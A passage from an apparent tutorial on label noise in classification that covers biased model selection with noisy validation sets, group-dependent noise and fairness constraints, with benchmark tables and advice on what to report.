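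With structured noise, the validation score changes little when the network makes mistakes in the noisy classes. Under the CIFAR-10 pattern, 60% of trucks are labelled as trucks and 40% as automobiles. If a network goes from recognising every truck to calling 40% of them automobiles, its accuracy on trucks, measured against the noisy labels, falls only from 60% to 52%. The same error rate on frogs, whose labels are clean, would lower the score from 100% to 60%. When training stops therefore depends mostly on the clean classes.

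Ma and colleagues measured the practical cost in their medical benchmark by reporting three accuracies on the test set for every method. One is the accuracy at the best pass, as in the earlier table. Another is the accuracy at the pass with the highest accuracy on the noisy validation set. The last is the average over the final passes:

| Data and method | Best pass | Chosen by noisy validation | End of training |
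|---|---|---|---|
| PathMNIST, 50% uniform noise, plain training | 93.8% | 93.0% | 52.3% |
| PathMNIST, 90% instance-dependent noise, plain training | 20.8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |
| DRTiD, plain training | 61.5% | 59.4% | 46.4% |
| DRTiD, Co-teaching | 48.2% | 36.9% | 38.3% |
| CheXpert, plain training | 43.1% | 34.3% | 37.1% |

In the first row, the noisy validation labels are as good as clean ones for this purpose, and using them improves the result by 41 points. On the retina photographs of DRTiD, they also work well for plain training, but with Co-teaching they lead to a network 11 points below its best. DRTiD has only 400 validation images, so chance also affects its results. On the chest X-rays of CheXpert, plain training would have done better if the validation set had been ignored and the final network used.

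A small clean validation set avoids the bias. When there are two classes and the noise depends only on the class, choosing the training pass with the lowest balanced error on the noisy labels also avoids it.

### Who bears the errors

When one class is noisier than another, the mistakes usually affect particular people. In the example with two classifiers, a team that trusts noisy accuracy picks the one that misses 200 more diseased patients and raises 80 fewer false alarms.

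Overall accuracy can hide such a failure. On DRTiD, Ma and colleagues found that DISC recognised almost nothing except class 0, yet its accuracy was 48% at its best pass. If class 0 is the healthy retina, this classifier labelled nearly every patient's eyes as healthy.

The same harm can affect one group of people within a class. Suppose doctors miss a disease in 40% of the women who have it and 5% of the men, and never diagnose it in a healthy person. By the formula for the shifted cut, a classifier trained on their diagnoses that can tell the sexes apart will predict disease in a woman only when its true probability is above 83%, and in a man when it is above 53%. If a man and a woman each have a 70% chance of being ill, the classifier will predict disease only for the man. A test set labelled by the same doctors would not reveal the problem.

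### Group-dependent noise and fairness remedies

When a classifier works better for some groups than for others, a common remedy is to add a constraint to its training, such as requiring it to find the same share of true positives in each group. Wang, Liu and Levy (*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise*, 2020) studied the effect of such constraints when one group's labels are less reliable.

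They first used Adult, a set of census records that researchers use to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They flipped 30% of the women's labels and left the men's alone. Then they trained one classifier without a constraint and one with it:

| Measure | Women, no constraint | Women, constraint | Men, no constraint | Men, constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positives found | 97.1% | 96.4% | 92.4% | 98.3% |
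| Negatives wrongly called positive | 53.4% | 78.1% | 46.8% | 84.3% |
| Accuracy | 91.6% | 88.3% | 80.4% | 73.0% |

The constraint narrowed the gap in positives found between the two groups from 4.7 points to 1.8, as intended. But both groups were worse off, and the men, whose labels were all correct, lost more. Judging by the accuracies, "positive" here means the lower income bracket, so the constrained classifier put 84% of the high-earning men in that bracket.

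A simple case shows why equal false alarm rates across groups are the wrong target when the labels are noisy. Two groups each contain 1,000 diseased and 1,000 healthy patients. Group A's labels are all correct, but annotators labelled 40% of group B's diseased patients healthy. A perfect classifier then has a measured false alarm rate of zero in group A and 28.6% in group B, where it flags 400 of the 1,400 patients labelled healthy. It could equalise the measured rates only by missing diseased patients in group B or flagging healthy ones in group A.

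Wang and colleagues also give a formula in which the true gap between groups grows in proportion to the difference between their flip rates. Their proof assumes that once we know the noisy label, the classifier's prediction adds no information about the true class. A perfect classifier violates this assumption, so the exact formula is doubtful, although the case above supports its direction.

Their own remedies use a separate pair of flip rates for each group. One is the unbiased loss of Natarajan and colleagues, applied group by group. The other, the group peer loss, subtracts the loss on randomly mismatched predictions and labels, which needs less knowledge of the noise. Both also adjust the constraint. On Adult, Wang and colleagues flipped 15% of the positive and 45% of the negative labels for women, and 55% and 35% for men. They estimated the rates with confident learning, tested on unaltered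 labels and averaged five runs. Each cell gives the accuracy and then the largest gap between groups in either error rate. Arrest is a set of criminal records with four groups by race and sex, and German is a set of 1,000 credit applications:

| Dataset | Clean labels, ordinary constraint | Noisy labels, ordinary constraint | Unbiased loss | Group peer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 83.8%, gap 0.5 | 76.1%, gap 8.4 | 76.0%, gap 1.4 | 75.1%, gap 1.7 |
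| Arrest | 66.0%, gap 5.9 | 53.7%, gap 12.9 | 58.8%, gap 2.5 | 57.6%, gap 1.4 |
| German | 74.5%, gap 0.7 | 70.5%, gap 2.7 | 71.5%, gap 11.1 | 70.5%, gap 1.6 |

The remedies closed most of the gap on Adult and Arrest, and on Arrest they also raised accuracy. The Adult result is less impressive than it looks because about 76% of the people in the data are in the lower bracket, so a classifier that put everyone there would be 76% accurate with no gap. With the true flip rates instead of estimates, the unbiased loss reached 81.2% accuracy with a gap of 1.5, so better estimates of the noise would help. On the small German dataset, the unbiased loss made the gap four times as wide.

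The remedies can also do harm when there is little noise. On the Adult dataset with no added noise, the unbiased loss lowered accuracy from 83.8% to 77.0% and widened the gap from 0.5 to 3.5 points. Practitioners should therefore measure the noise in each group before correcting for it or imposing equal rates.

### What to report

A report on a classifier trained and tested on noisy data should give the results for each class and for each group of people the classifier will affect. It should also give both noise rates of each class, with their uncertainty. It should say who checked the test labels, how they chose the examples, whether they could see the old labels or a model's suggestions, and what they did with unclear cases. Finally, it should state the rule for choosing the final network, because choosing it on the clean test set makes the result look better than it is.

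The method used to correct the test labels should be independent of the method used in training. In *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*, Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) took nine datasets, added label noise that depended on group membership, and compared six programs that correct labels automatically. When they corrected the test labels with the same program as the training labels, three of the six programs made the classifiers appear to perform better than they did on the original test labels.

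For the sensitive classifier in the earlier example, in the case where annotators missed the faint scans, the core of such a report could look like this:

| Measure | Diseased | Healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Test scans with this label | 650 | 1,350 |
| Labels an expert rechecked | 200 | 200 |
| Wrong-label share (95% interval) | 7.5% (4.6% to 12.0%) | 29.5% (23.6% to 36.2%) |
| Estimated flip rate | 40% | 5% |
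| Score on the original labels | 93% | 71% |
| Score on the rechecked labels, scaled up (approximate 95% interval) | 90% (85% to 95%) | 90% (85% to 95%) |

Most of the classifier's apparent false alarms are for diseased patients whom the annotators missed, so a reader who saw only the scores on the original labels would wrongly conclude that it raises far too many false alarms.
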